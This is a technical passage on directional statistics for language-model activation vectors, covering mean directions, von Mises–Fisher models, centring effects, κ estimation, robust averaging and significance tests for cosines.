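# Directional Statistics for Neural Activation Vectors: Averaging, Testing and Clustering Directions

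## Directions, lengths and the basic summaries

Directional statistics is the branch of statistics that deals with directions, such as compass bearings, the flight paths of migrating birds or the magnetisation of rocks. It treats each observation as an arrow of length one, or equivalently a point on a circle or sphere, and adapts averages, measures of spread, tests and probability distributions to these points. Much of the theory began with problems in two and three dimensions. Researchers who study a neural network's internal vectors now work with similar data in thousands of dimensions, because they often keep the vectors' directions and discard their lengths.

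### Activation vectors, norm and direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the list it received. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, each activation vector has 5,376 entries.

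Any nonzero activation vector can be split into a norm and a direction. The norm is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries, and the direction is the vector divided by its norm. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the direction by the norm gives the original vector, so the split loses no information.

The usual way to say how far apart two vectors lie, Euclidean distance, mixes the two parts. If a has norm r, b has norm s, and θ is the angle between them, then

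‖a − b‖² = r² + s² − 2rs cos θ.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors' directions, which equals cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite) and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different results for the same network. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, followed residual-stream vectors through six language models and compared each intermediate vector with the final one for the same text. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the direction moved toward its final value while the Euclidean distance hardly changed. This can happen because, in the distance formula, growth in length can cancel the effect of better alignment. For example, if the final norm s is 1, an intermediate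 vector with norm 0.2 and cosine 0.1 is at distance exactly 1 from the final vector, and so is one with norm 0.8 and cosine 0.4.

When both vectors have length one, the squared Euclidean distance is ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so the pair with the higher cosine always has the smaller distance. Much of the choice between "Euclidean" and "spherical" methods is therefore a choice about whether to normalise first.

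### Why the length gets dropped

One reason is that designers insert normalisation layers into deep networks, partly to make training more stable. The most common type today is RMSNorm, and Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe its geometry in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*. RMSNorm first divides a vector a with d entries by the root mean square of those entries, which equals ‖a‖/√d. The result, √d · a/‖a‖, has norm √d whatever the norm of a, so this step projects the vector onto a sphere. The layer then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain, and because the gains generally differ, the sphere becomes an ellipsoid.

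LayerNorm, the older type, first subtracts the average of the entries from every entry, which removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). This step may do very little in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that in the language models it compared, including those trained without the subtraction, the vectors had on average no component along that direction anyway. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the rescaled vectors land slightly inside the sphere, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) points out.

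Apart from that constant, doubling an activation vector does not change the output of RMSNorm. Any part of the network that reads its input through such a layer therefore responds only to the vector's direction. This is a good reason to study directions, but the norm still has an effect. In the common Pre-LN arrangement, the network normalises only the copy that it feeds into each sub-layer, then adds the result to the unnormalised residual stream, so a given addition turns a long vector less than a short one. How much this affects behaviour is a question for the steering experiments.

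The other reason predates these networks and comes from text retrieval, where a long document produces a longer vector of word counts than a short document on the same subject. Sra (2016), in *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning*, cites substantial evidence that scaling document vectors to unit length removes this bias and gives better results, and that cosine similarity works better than Euclidean distance for comparing and clustering texts. The practice carried over to embeddings and activations. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, warns that a weak and a strong response to a medical treatment can have the same pattern and differ only in size, in which case normalising makes them identical. This warning also applies to activations.

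### Averaging, comparing, clustering

Three operations make up most of what researchers do with collections of activation vectors.

The first is averaging. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar method that starts with 600 stories for each emotion. The method averages the activation vectors over the tokens of each story, then over the stories, which gives one vector per emotion at each layer. It then removes the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral stories. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) instead subtracts the mean activation over 100 baseline words.

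Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors for 1,036 concepts and compares them this way. The vector for warmth versus coldness has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035, while vectors for related concepts align with it much more closely.

Clustering sorts vectors into groups without labels. Practice varies more here, and some work keeps the norm. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes 1,000 internal vectors for each of 24 tasks from GR00T N1.5, a model that controls robots, and merges them step by step into larger groups by Euclidean distance. It also warns that no single distance measure suits every layer.

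### Mean direction and spread

The unit sphere in d dimensions is the set of all vectors with d entries and norm one. It is a circle when d = 2 and the surface of a ball when d = 3.

The average of n unit vectors is their sum divided by n, and it nearly always falls inside the sphere. Its direction is the mean direction, and its length is the mean resultant length, R̄, which is 1 if all the vectors are identical and 0 if they cancel. The spherical variance is 1 − R̄.

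A worked case in the plane needs only three vectors. The documentation of SciPy's *directional_stats*, a function in a widely used Python library, takes the pair (3, 4) and (6, −8); add (1, 0) as a third. Their norms are 5, 10 and 1, so their directions are

(0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (1, 0).

The three directions sum to (2.2, 0), and dividing by three gives (0.733, 0). The mean direction is therefore (1, 0), with R̄ = 0.733 and spherical variance 0.267. Averaging the raw vectors instead gives (3.33, −1.33), which points about 22° below the horizontal axis because the long vector (6, −8) has more weight in the average.

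Software and textbooks define directional variance differently. SciPy lists 1 − R̄, 1 − R̄² and 2(1 − R̄), and returns only R̄ so that users can choose. The average squared distance from the unit vectors to their mean direction is 2(1 − R̄), here 0.533. The average squared distance to their plain average, which lies inside the sphere, is 1 − R̄², here 0.462. All three measures rise as R̄ falls, so they always rank samples by spread in the same order.

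R̄ also has an exact link to cosine similarity. Squaring the length of the average and multiplying out gives

R̄² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average cosine over all pairs).

In the example, the pairwise cosines are −0.28, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average is 0.307, for which the formula gives R̄² = 0.538, so R̄ = 0.733. A researcher who reports the average pairwise cosine has therefore in effect reported R̄.

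*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed a vector for each of 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B by recording the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and subtracting the average over 100 unrelated words. The vectors had a mean norm of 4,664, with a standard deviation of 982, and an average pairwise cosine of 0.032. If that average covers all 500 vectors, R̄ is about 0.18, compared with about 0.045 for purely random directions, so a weak common direction seems to remain after the subtraction. The cosines also had a standard deviation of 0.281, about twenty times what random directions in 5,376 dimensions would produce, so the vectors have a lot of structure even though their average cosine is near zero.

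R̄ cannot distinguish two tight clusters at opposite ends of the sphere from an evenly scattered sample, because it is near 0 for both. If the vectors cancel exactly, the mean direction does not exist, and Kulkarni argues that software should not silently report one.

### The von Mises–Fisher distribution

Summaries describe a sample. To say how uncertain a mean direction is, or how probable it is that a vector belongs to one cluster and not another, one needs a probability distribution on the sphere. The simplest with a preferred direction is the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution. Its density at a unit vector u is

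f(u) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·u), with C(κ) = κ^ν / [(2π)^(d/2) I_ν(κ)] and ν = d/2 − 1.

Here μ is a unit vector, the mean direction, and μ·u is the cosine of the angle between u and μ. The concentration κ ≥ 0 controls how fast the density falls as that angle grows. At κ = 0 the distribution is uniform over the sphere (C then takes its limiting value), and as κ grows without bound the distribution concentrates at μ. With κ = 1, the density at μ is about 7.4 times the density at the opposite pole. I_ν, the modified Bessel function of the first kind, appears only in the constant C, which makes the total probability equal one. In three dimensions C simplifies to κ/(4π sinh κ). Some books measure density relative to the uniform distribution instead of surface area, which only multiplies C by the area of the sphere.

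The density depends on u only through its angle to μ, so the distribution spreads equally in every direction around μ. It is a close relative of the Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, as Shi, Li and Cai (2018), in *Spherical Regression under Mismatch Corruption with Application to Automated Knowledge Translation*, note. Take a Gaussian vector z with mean μ and variance 1/κ in every coordinate. Its density is proportional to

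exp(−κ‖z − μ‖²/2) = exp(−κ(‖z‖² − 2 μ·z + 1)/2).

If we keep only outcomes with ‖z‖ = 1, the bracket becomes 2 − 2 μ·z and the whole expression becomes exp(−κ) exp(κ μ·z). The first factor is constant, and the second is the vMF density up to a normalizing constant. If the Gaussian has a mean of length m and variance σ² per coordinate, the same steps give κ = m/σ².

Normalising activations divides every vector by its norm, whereas conditioning on unit length keeps only the vectors that already have length one. For Gaussian vectors, normalising produces a projected normal distribution, which in general is not vMF. The vMF model is therefore a convenient approximation for normalised activations, even if the raw activations are Gaussian. One argument for using it is that it has the greatest entropy among all distributions on the sphere with a given average vector, so it adds the least structure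 beyond that average.

The value of κ means little without the dimension. For an R̄ of 0.5, Sra's approximation for estimating κ gives about 1.8 in three dimensions and about 3,600 in 5,376 dimensions.

The distribution is named after Richard von Mises, whose version covers the circle, and Ronald Fisher, who treated the sphere in *Dispersion on a Sphere* (1953). Fisher used measurements of Icelandic lava as his examples. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the geologist J. Hospers had found old flows magnetised in the opposite direction to today's field. *Fisher's legacy of directional statistics, and beyond to statistics on manifolds* (Mardia, 2025) reanalyses both of Fisher's samples. Nine measurements from the flow of 1947–48 give κ = 39.5, a scatter of roughly 9° along each axis. Mardia remarks that ordinary statistics on a flat map of the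 data would have been adequate for this sample. The other sample, 45 measurements from the early Quaternary, gives κ = 7.5, which is too scattered for the flat approximation. Its mean direction was 3.9° from the exact reverse of the simple dipole field that Fisher used as the reference, and the test did not reject a full reversal.

Fisher developed a new theory because directions measured in geology were too scattered for geologists to ignore the curvature of the sphere. Gauss had developed the theory of errors for astronomers and surveyors, who measured angles precisely enough to ignore it. Even in geology, the data seldom fit Fisher's model exactly. Love writes in the encyclopedia entry *Fisher Statistics* that palaeomagnetic data seldom follow the distribution strictly and that its real use is as a benchmark for measuring departures.

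### The compass example

Introductions to the subject usually start with a simpler example of how averaging angles can fail. A ship records two headings, 2° and 358°, both almost due north. Their arithmetic mean is 180°, due south. If we instead write each heading as a unit vector whose first coordinate points north, we get (0.9994, 0.0349) and (0.9994, −0.0349). Their average is (0.9994, 0), which points to 0° and has length R̄ = 0.9994.

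The same thing happens with real measurements. Kulkarni uses 24 hourly wind directions from New York's JFK Airport on one day in January 2013. Their arithmetic mean is 232.5° if north is written as 360° and 82.5° if it is written as 0°. The mean direction is 6.3° in both cases.

The error in the compass example comes from averaging angles, whose labels jump from 360 back to 0 at an arbitrary point. Activation researchers instead average vectors entry by entry, which is the textbook remedy for this error, since the entries are ordinary numbers with no such jump. The compass example is therefore no evidence against this practice. If the practice goes wrong, it must be for another reason. Long vectors may outweigh short ones, as (6, −8) did above. The directions may also agree too little for their mean to describe them, or spread so unevenly that a single κ misstates the uncertainty.

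## When the ordinary average gives the right direction

The mean direction is the ordinary average rescaled to unit length. It minimizes the total squared distance to the data among points on the sphere, and it is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the vMF model's mean direction.

### Two short proofs

Let u₁, …, uₙ be unit vectors with sum S, and look for the unit vector m with the smallest total squared distance to them. Each squared distance is 2 − 2 m·uᵢ, so

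Σ ‖uᵢ − m‖² = 2n − 2 m·S.

Only the term m·S depends on m. It equals ‖S‖ times the cosine of the angle between m and S, so it is largest when m points along S. The best m is therefore S/‖S‖, and the ordinary average S/n points the same way. Kulkarni gives this argument for the circle, but it works in any dimension. It fails only if S is zero, because every m then does equally well.

For the likelihood, take the logarithm of the vMF density and add it up over the sample:

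log-likelihood = n log C(κ) + κ μ·S.

Again, only μ·S depends on the direction, and for any κ above zero the best μ is S/‖S‖. The estimate of the mean direction is therefore the same even if κ is unknown or badly estimated.

The ordinary average can also give the right direction when the data don't follow a vMF distribution. If the distribution is symmetric about μ and favours directions near μ, the true average vector points along μ, and the sample average approaches it as the sample grows. *Nonparametric statistics on manifolds with applications to shape spaces* (2008) proves more generally that the point on a curved surface with the smallest expected squared straight-line distance to the data is the ordinary mean projected onto the surface, and that the sample version converges to the true one if that projection is unique. On the unit sphere, projecting means rescaling to length one, so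 the projection is unique unless the mean is zero.

Fitting a vMF distribution to one group of normalised activations just to find its centre therefore gains nothing over averaging. But the average can lie so close to the origin that its direction is mostly noise. *A Lower Bound for Estimating Fréchet Means* (2024) makes this point about the sphere, where the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but with a constant that grows as the true average vector gets shorter. If that vector has length R, the sampling error in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to it and has length about √((1 − R²)/n), so the tangent of the angular error is about √((1 − R²)/n)/R. With 100 vectors, the angular error is about 10° if R is 0.5 and about 63° if R is 0.05.

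### Distance along the surface

Straight-line distance cuts through the inside of the sphere. We could instead measure distance along the surface, which on a unit sphere is the angle in radians. The point with the smallest total squared angle to the data is the geodesic mean. Statisticians also call it the intrinsic mean, and they call the rescaled average the extrinsic mean. Both are Fréchet means, which are points that minimise expected squared distance, although people often use that name only for the geodesic mean.

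The geodesic mean and the direction of the ordinary average can differ. For three directions in the plane at 0°, 0° and 120°, the geodesic mean is the average of the angles, 40°. The unit vectors sum to (1.5, 0.866), so their ordinary average points to 30°. The difference is much smaller when the directions are close together. For 0°, 0° and 12°, the geodesic mean is 4° and the ordinary average points to 3.99°.

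The gap arises because distant points have more influence on the geodesic mean than on the rescaled average. In the geodesic mean, a point pulls on the centre in proportion to its angle θ from the centre. In the rescaled average, the pull is proportional to sin θ, which is nearly equal to θ for small angles but peaks at 90° and falls back to zero at 180°.

The rescaled average and the geodesic mean also agree exactly when every point is at the same angle from the centre, however large that angle is. Let tᵢ be the unit vector that points from the centre toward uᵢ along the surface, and θᵢ the angle between the centre and uᵢ. The rescaled average satisfies Σ sin θᵢ tᵢ = 0, and the geodesic mean satisfies Σ θᵢ tᵢ = 0. If the angles are all equal, both conditions reduce to Σ tᵢ = 0. This matters in high dimensions, where the points of a vMF sample lie at nearly equal angles from their mean.

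The geodesic mean may not be unique. *Differential Geometry for Model Independent Analysis of Images and Other Non-Euclidean Data* (2018) cites a theorem by Afsari that guarantees uniqueness if all the data lie within an open hemisphere, that is, within less than 90° of some point. The geodesic mean also takes more computation than the rescaled average, as *Spherical Principal Curves* (2020) notes, and the two are close when the data occupy a small region. As a rule of thumb, *Diffusion Means in Geometric Spaces* (2021) suggests using the geodesic mean for concentrated data and the rescaled average for very spread-out data. The choice hardly matters for concentrated data, so there seems to be little reason to compute a geodesic mean of activation directions.

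### Normalise first, then average

The proofs assume unit vectors. Researchers often average the raw activations and normalise only the result, which weights each direction by its vector's norm.

Suppose nine vectors have norm 1 and point along the first axis, and a tenth has norm 100 and points along the second. Their sum is (9, 100), which lies 85° from the direction of the first nine. If we normalise each vector before adding, the sum is (9, 1), which lies 6° from that direction.

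Language models do produce vectors this uneven. A few tokens, often including the first in the text, acquire enormous values in a few entries, which researchers call massive activations. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these tokens reach levels hundreds or even thousands of times those of other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that early layers add the extreme values to the residual stream, middle layers carry them along, and late layers cancel them by adding extreme values of the opposite sign. These values therefore distort a raw average more in some layers than in others. In a middle layer, if the first token of a 500-token text has 1,000 times the norm of every other token, it has about twice the weight of all the others put together. Normalising every vector first cuts that token's share to one part in 500. Leaving it out of the average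 also works.

When norms vary only moderately, the order of normalizing and averaging matters much less. If a vector's norm is independent of its direction, the raw average and the mean direction approach the same direction in large samples. The raw average is noisier because its uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. Its sampling variance is larger by a factor of 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. For the 500 concept vectors from Gemma 3 27B, c is about 0.21 and the factor is 1.04, so the order would hardly matter unless long vectors tend to point in a different direction from short ones.

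If they do, the two averages measure different things. A long vector might mean that the model represents a concept more strongly in that example, in which case a researcher may want it to count for more. Otherwise, normalising first is the safer default, and SciPy's function does this unless the user turns it off.

### Directions without a sign

Some directions have an arbitrary sign. For example, software that computes a principal component, the line along which a data set varies most, may return v or −v, and both describe the same line. Statisticians call such data axial.

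Averaging fails here because vectors with opposite signs cancel. Kulkarni's example has six directions in the plane, at 10°, 190°, 12°, 192°, 8° and 188°. Their unit vectors sum to zero, even though they all lie close to a single line oriented at 10°.

The remedy is to replace each vector with something that does not change when its sign flips. The outer product u uᵀ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth entries of u. Two minus signs cancel, so u and −u give the same matrix. Now look for the unit vector m with the largest total squared cosine to the data:

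Σ (m·uᵢ)² = mᵀ (Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ) m.

The solution is the leading eigenvector of the summed matrix, the direction that the matrix stretches most. For Kulkarni's six directions, this eigenvector points to 10° (or 190°), and its average squared cosine with them is 0.999. The calculation is the same as finding the first principal component without subtracting the mean.

The Watson and Bingham distributions model axes. The Watson distribution has a density proportional to exp(κ(μ·u)²), which is the vMF density with the cosine squared. Sra gives its maximum-likelihood axis as the leading eigenvector if κ is positive. If κ is negative, the data gather around the great circle perpendicular to μ, and the estimate is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The Bingham distribution replaces the single axis with a symmetric matrix K and has a density proportional to exp(uᵀKu), so its spread can differ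 between directions. Dümbgen and Haslebacher (2025), in *Nonparametric Smoothing of Directional and Axial Data*, describe it as the axial counterpart of the Gaussian because it has the greatest entropy for a given average of u uᵀ. They needed it for cracks in the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, which have an orientation but no front end.

In the plane, one can double every angle, average the resulting directions as usual, and halve the angle of the average. Doubling turns 10° and 190° into 20° and 380°, which are the same direction. Dümbgen and Haslebacher show that it also turns a Bingham distribution on the circle into a vMF distribution. Angle doubling does not extend to thousands of dimensions, so the eigenvector is still needed there.

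The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so a researcher who wants it to point towards "more honest" rather than "less honest", for example, has to choose the sign using labelled examples. If the signs of the original vectors were meaningful, squaring the cosine discards that information.

### Several clusters

A mean direction suits a sample with one centre. If half the vectors cluster tightly around one direction and half around a perpendicular one, the mean direction lies 45° from both, where there may be no data at all. With k equally large, tight clusters at right angles to one another, the cosine between the mean direction and each cluster is 1/√k, so with ten clusters the angle is about 72°.

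R̄ can't be used to detect this case, since it also equals 1/√k here and a single diffuse cluster could have the same value. A histogram of the pairwise cosines can distinguish the two, even though the average cosine is about the same in both. For two tight, perpendicular clusters, R̄ is 0.71 and the cosines are concentrated near 0 and 1. For a single vMF cluster in thousands of dimensions with the same R̄, nearly all the cosines are close to 0.5.

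### The choice of origin

Directions and cosines always depend on the choice of origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Centring them, which means subtracting their average, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

Activation vectors tend to resemble the uncentred pair because they share a large common component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this component in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 by averaging the activations for each token type (vocabulary item), then averaging over types. The norm of this overall average grew from 35 to 379 across GPT-2's layers. The distance between a type's average and the overall average was typically about 0.8 of that norm in the early and middle layers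 and 0.3 in the last. If two types share only the overall average, and their deviations from it are perpendicular to it and to each other, these ratios imply a cosine between them of about 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 0.92 in the last.

The size of the effect varies between models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports anisotropy scores for twelve models, each at its best layer, from 0.491 for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B. A raw cosine of 0.9 between two concepts could be unusually high in one model and unusually low in another.

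The shared part also makes cosines depend on how many tokens one averages. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each token's activation as a fixed shared vector plus random noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves the shared vector intact and shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n. If the noise is as long as the shared vector, the cosine is about 0.5 between two single tokens, about 0.91 between two averages over 10 tokens, and about 0.99 between two averages over 100 tokens, so long texts have high cosines whatever they are about.

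Centring can change a conclusion. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compared the average embeddings of a population of agents from one sampling time to the next. The raw cosine of about 0.96 suggested great stability, but centring reduced it to between 0.36 and 0.39. Centring can also improve predictions. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicted the similarity of words inside language models from a set of predictors that included the models' own word associations. Together, they explained on average 59% of the variance in the centred cosines and 50% in the raw ones.

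Centring does not always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) studied a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups and checked whether groups with similar survey answers had similar vectors. The vectors shared a strong common direction. The norm of their average was 0.950 times their average norm, a ratio that equals R̄ when all norms are equal. Centring raised the overall correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301. But the relevant comparisons were within one type of group, such as combinations of age and political party, and centring lowered the correlation in all three types tested, so the study kept the raw vectors. The overall gain presumably came from differences between types.

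Centred cosines also contain a trap, which *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) sets out. Vectors centred at their own average sum to zero. If there are K of them, all with norm r, expanding the squared length of that sum gives

0 = Kr² + K(K − 1) r² × (average pairwise cosine),

so the average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the vectors were. For two vectors it is always −1. The −1 for (10, 1) and (10, −1) therefore shows only that the origin moved, and any other pair of distinct vectors would have given the same number. The paper withdraws evidence from its authors' own earlier report on these grounds.

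The same identity helps interpret the results of *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which examines claims that a certain kind of sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into a dictionary of directions) finds nearly the same directions each time it is trained. For cluster centres of activations from the language model Pythia-160m, the paper reports an average pairwise cosine of 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. The first number is more useful because it means that any method that keeps its directions near the data's overall average will look stable even if it has learned nothing. The drop to 0.002 is weaker evidence that the centred directions are evenly spread, because the identity pushes this average toward zero for any large set of vectors with similar norms.

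It is better to estimate the shared part from other data, such as neutral texts or unrelated words, and subtract that estimate. This does not constrain the average cosine of the vectors of interest. Subtracting one activation from another, as when contrasting two versions of a prompt, also removes whatever the two share.

### Why small samples look aligned

R̄ has a bias that matters when there are few vectors. The exact link between R̄ and the pairwise cosines shows where it comes from. Solved for the cosines, it reads

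average pairwise cosine = (nR̄² − 1)/(n − 1).

For n directions chosen uniformly at random, the expected cosine of each pair is zero, so the expected value of R̄² is 1/n and R̄ is typically about 1/√n. That is 0.45 for five vectors, 0.32 for ten and 0.1 for a hundred. The expected value of R̄² is the same in any number of dimensions, but R̄ varies less around 1/√n as the number of dimensions grows, and hardly varies at all in thousands of dimensions.

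Comparisons between groups of different sizes are affected most. Suppose two concepts have equally consistent directions, each with a true average vector of length 0.2. A sample of 20 vectors will give an R̄ of about 0.30 and a sample of 200 about 0.21, so the concept with fewer examples will look more coherent.

The average pairwise cosine does not have this problem. Jabbar, Jiang and Popov (2026), in *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution*, use it as an unbiased estimate of the squared length of the true average vector. It is unbiased because the expected dot product of two independent draws is the dot product of their expected values. Neuroscientists apply the same formula to the timing of brain rhythms, for instance in *Quantifying Neural Oscillatory Synchronization*. Five vectors with R̄ = 0.5 have an average pairwise cosine of 0.0625,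 and its square root, 0.25, is a fairer estimate of R than 0.5. The average pairwise cosine can be negative in a small sample, in which case one sets it to zero before taking the root.

The activations must be independent. A thousand token activations from ten texts are not, because tokens in the same text resemble one another. One way to handle this is to average cosines only over pairs from different texts. Significance tests determine how far above zero the average cosine must be to count as evidence of agreement.

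### Estimating κ

The mean direction did not depend on κ, but κ does depend on R̄. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the κ that makes the model's average cosine to μ equal to the observed R̄:

A(κ) = R̄, with A(κ) = I_{d/2}(κ)/I_{d/2−1}(κ).

This equation has no exact solution in simple functions, but a good approximation is easy to derive. A standard identity for Bessel functions says that 1/A(κ) equals d/κ plus the same ratio for dimension d + 2. When d is large, adding two dimensions makes little difference, so we can replace that last ratio with R̄. This gives 1/R̄ ≈ d/κ + R̄, or κ ≈ dR̄/(1 − R̄²). *On PyTorch Implementation of Density Estimators for von Mises-Fisher and Its Mixture* (2021) describes this step and the small correction that researchers add to the numerator. The result is the usual formula:

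κ ≈ R̄(d − R̄²)/(1 − R̄²).

Sra calls it remarkably accurate in practice and recommends two steps of Newton's method for anyone who needs more precision. Those steps require Bessel functions, which are awkward to compute when d is large.

For R̄ = 0.5 and d = 3, the formula gives 0.5 × 2.75/0.75 = 1.83. The exact answer is 1.80. For d = 4,096, a common size for activation vectors, the formula gives 0.5 × 4,095.75/0.75, or about 2,730. The last column below uses the fact that in high dimensions nearly all points lie at an angle of about arccos R̄ from the mean direction.

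| R̄ | κ for d = 3 | κ for d = 4,096 | Typical angle from the mean direction, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 414 | 84° |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2,730 | 60° |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19,400 | 26° |
| 0.99 | 100 | 204,000 | 8° |

A κ of 2,730 puts nearly every point within about 4° of the mean direction μ in three dimensions, but about 60° from it in 4,096 dimensions. The amount of surface at angle θ from μ is proportional to sin^(d−2) θ, so in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere lies close to 90° from μ. The density falls as θ grows, but the available area increases up to 90°, and for κ = 2,730 the product of the two peaks at 60°.

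They balance within a narrow range of angles. Jabbar and colleagues give the variance of the cosine to μ as the derivative A′(κ), which makes the standard deviation here about 0.0105. That is 0.7° in angle, so about 95% of the points lie between 58.6° and 61.4° from the mean direction. For d = 3 and the same R̄, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.44, and the points spread over the whole sphere.

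In the 4,096-dimensional case, the density is highest at μ, where it is e^1365 times the density at 60°. Yet the chance that a point falls within 30° of μ is less than one in 10^500. Two points from the distribution typically have a cosine of 0.25, or an angle of about 76°, so each is closer to the mean than to any other point. A mean direction can therefore summarise a group well even if no member lies close to it, so a researcher cannot judge a concept vector by whether single examples are close to it.

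The upward bias in R̄ also inflates the estimate of κ, especially in high dimensions. Ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an R̄ of about 0.316, for which the formula gives a κ of about 1,440, although the true value is zero.

Jabbar and colleagues prove that no formula can remove this bias entirely, because κ has no unbiased estimator for any dimension or sample size. Their proof treats κμ as a single vector. The expected value of any estimator changes smoothly as this vector moves, including through the origin. If the vector moves along a straight line through the origin, with position t, its length κ is |t|, so an unbiased estimator would need an expected value of |t|. But |t| has a sharp corner at zero, so it can't be the expected value of any estimator. The square, t², has no corner, so they estimate κ² instead, as a series in powers of R².

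In their simulations on the circle, with a true κ² of 1 and 20 observations, maximum likelihood overestimated κ² by 40% on average, and the new estimator by 1%. A simpler correction, which replaces R̄ with the square root of the average pairwise cosine and then solves for κ, often did nearly as well. In 100 dimensions, this correction was almost indistinguishable from the full method when κ² was 100, except in the smallest samples, but every method did badly when κ² was 1.

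Their test on word embeddings is less convincing. They sorted 42,411 words, each a unit vector in 100 dimensions, into 20 clusters. Maximum likelihood gave a larger κ² than the new estimator in every cluster, by up to 24%, and they concluded that maximum likelihood is probably wrong. But they used only the first three terms of their series. In high dimensions the series is close to d²(R² + 2R⁴ + 3R⁶ + …), and in the cluster with the largest gap R is about 0.64. Dropping the later terms would by itself make the maximum-likelihood value look about 23% too high. That cluster has 446 words, so the small-sample bias should be around 1%. The correction therefore matters for tens of vectors, and much less for hundreds unless the directions are close to random.

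### Outliers and robust averages

Once vectors have unit length, no single one can dominate an average, but a group of stray vectors can still turn it. Suppose a fraction ε of the vectors are stray and the rest have an average vector of length R. In the worst case, the stray vectors turn the mean direction by an angle whose sine is ε/((1 − ε)R). With 10% stray vectors, this angle is about 6° if R is near 1 and about 13° if R is 0.5. If R is 0.1, they can turn the mean to any direction.

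The mean direction breaks down completely once ε reaches R/(1 + R), which is close to one half for tightly concentrated data and close to zero for dispersed data. *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* explains that no estimator of direction that rotates along with the data can tolerate more than half bad observations, and that the tolerable share becomes small as the data approach uniformity. When the good data barely agree on a direction, a few bad points can outweigh them, whichever of these estimators is used.

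For concentrated data, robust methods help more. Kato and Eguchi (2012), in *Robust estimation of location and concentration parameters for the von Mises-Fisher distribution*, studied how much one extra observation shifts the maximum-likelihood estimate of κμ. An observation directly opposite the mean shifts it most, and this effect, relative to that of an observation at the mean, grows without limit as κ increases. Such an observation shortens the sum of the vectors without changing its direction, so the error is in the estimate of κ. To reduce this error, they weight each vector u by exp(βκ μ·u), which favours vectors near the current centre, then re-estimate μ and κ with a correction for the weighting, and repeat until the values settle.

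The tuning constant β must be chosen carefully in high dimensions. With κ = 2,730 and β = 0.1, a vector whose cosine to μ is one standard deviation above average would get about 18 times the weight of an average one, so a few ordinary vectors would determine the result. In *Divergence-based Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Directional Data via von Mises-Fisher models*, Nakagawa, Tsuruta and colleagues (2025) extend the approach so that it also estimates uncertainty. They say that no universally best choice of the tuning constant is known.

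A simpler option is a spherical median, which minimises the total distance to the data points instead of the total squared distance. *Robust Extrinsic Regression Analysis for Manifold Valued Data* (2021) shows that it is robust on simulated circular data with outliers and heavy tails. Another option is to split the sample into subsets, compute the mean direction of each and take the median of those means. *Robust Optimization and Inference on Manifolds* (2020) found that this was almost always closer to the true mean direction than the overall mean was in simulations with vMF data and outliers.

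A median helps more when the activations are concentrated, because it in effect weights each vector by the inverse of its distance from the centre. An outlier at 90° gets 6% of the weight of a good vector if the good vectors lie 5° from the centre, but 71% if they lie at 60°, as in the 4,096-dimensional example. When directions are this spread out, finding and removing the faulty inputs will probably help more than using a robust average.

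## Testing whether directions agree

Any two directions have a cosine, and almost any sample has a mean direction, even when the directions are unrelated. A significance test compares the observed value with the values that chance would produce. For activation vectors, the hard part is choosing a realistic model of chance.

### One cosine

Suppose two concept vectors in a layer with 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of 0.1. The simplest comparison is with two directions chosen uniformly at random. We can rotate the sphere until one lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then the first entry of the other. The squares of a unit vector's d entries sum to one, so each square has mean 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 0.016, so 0.1 looks more than six standard deviations above the mean.

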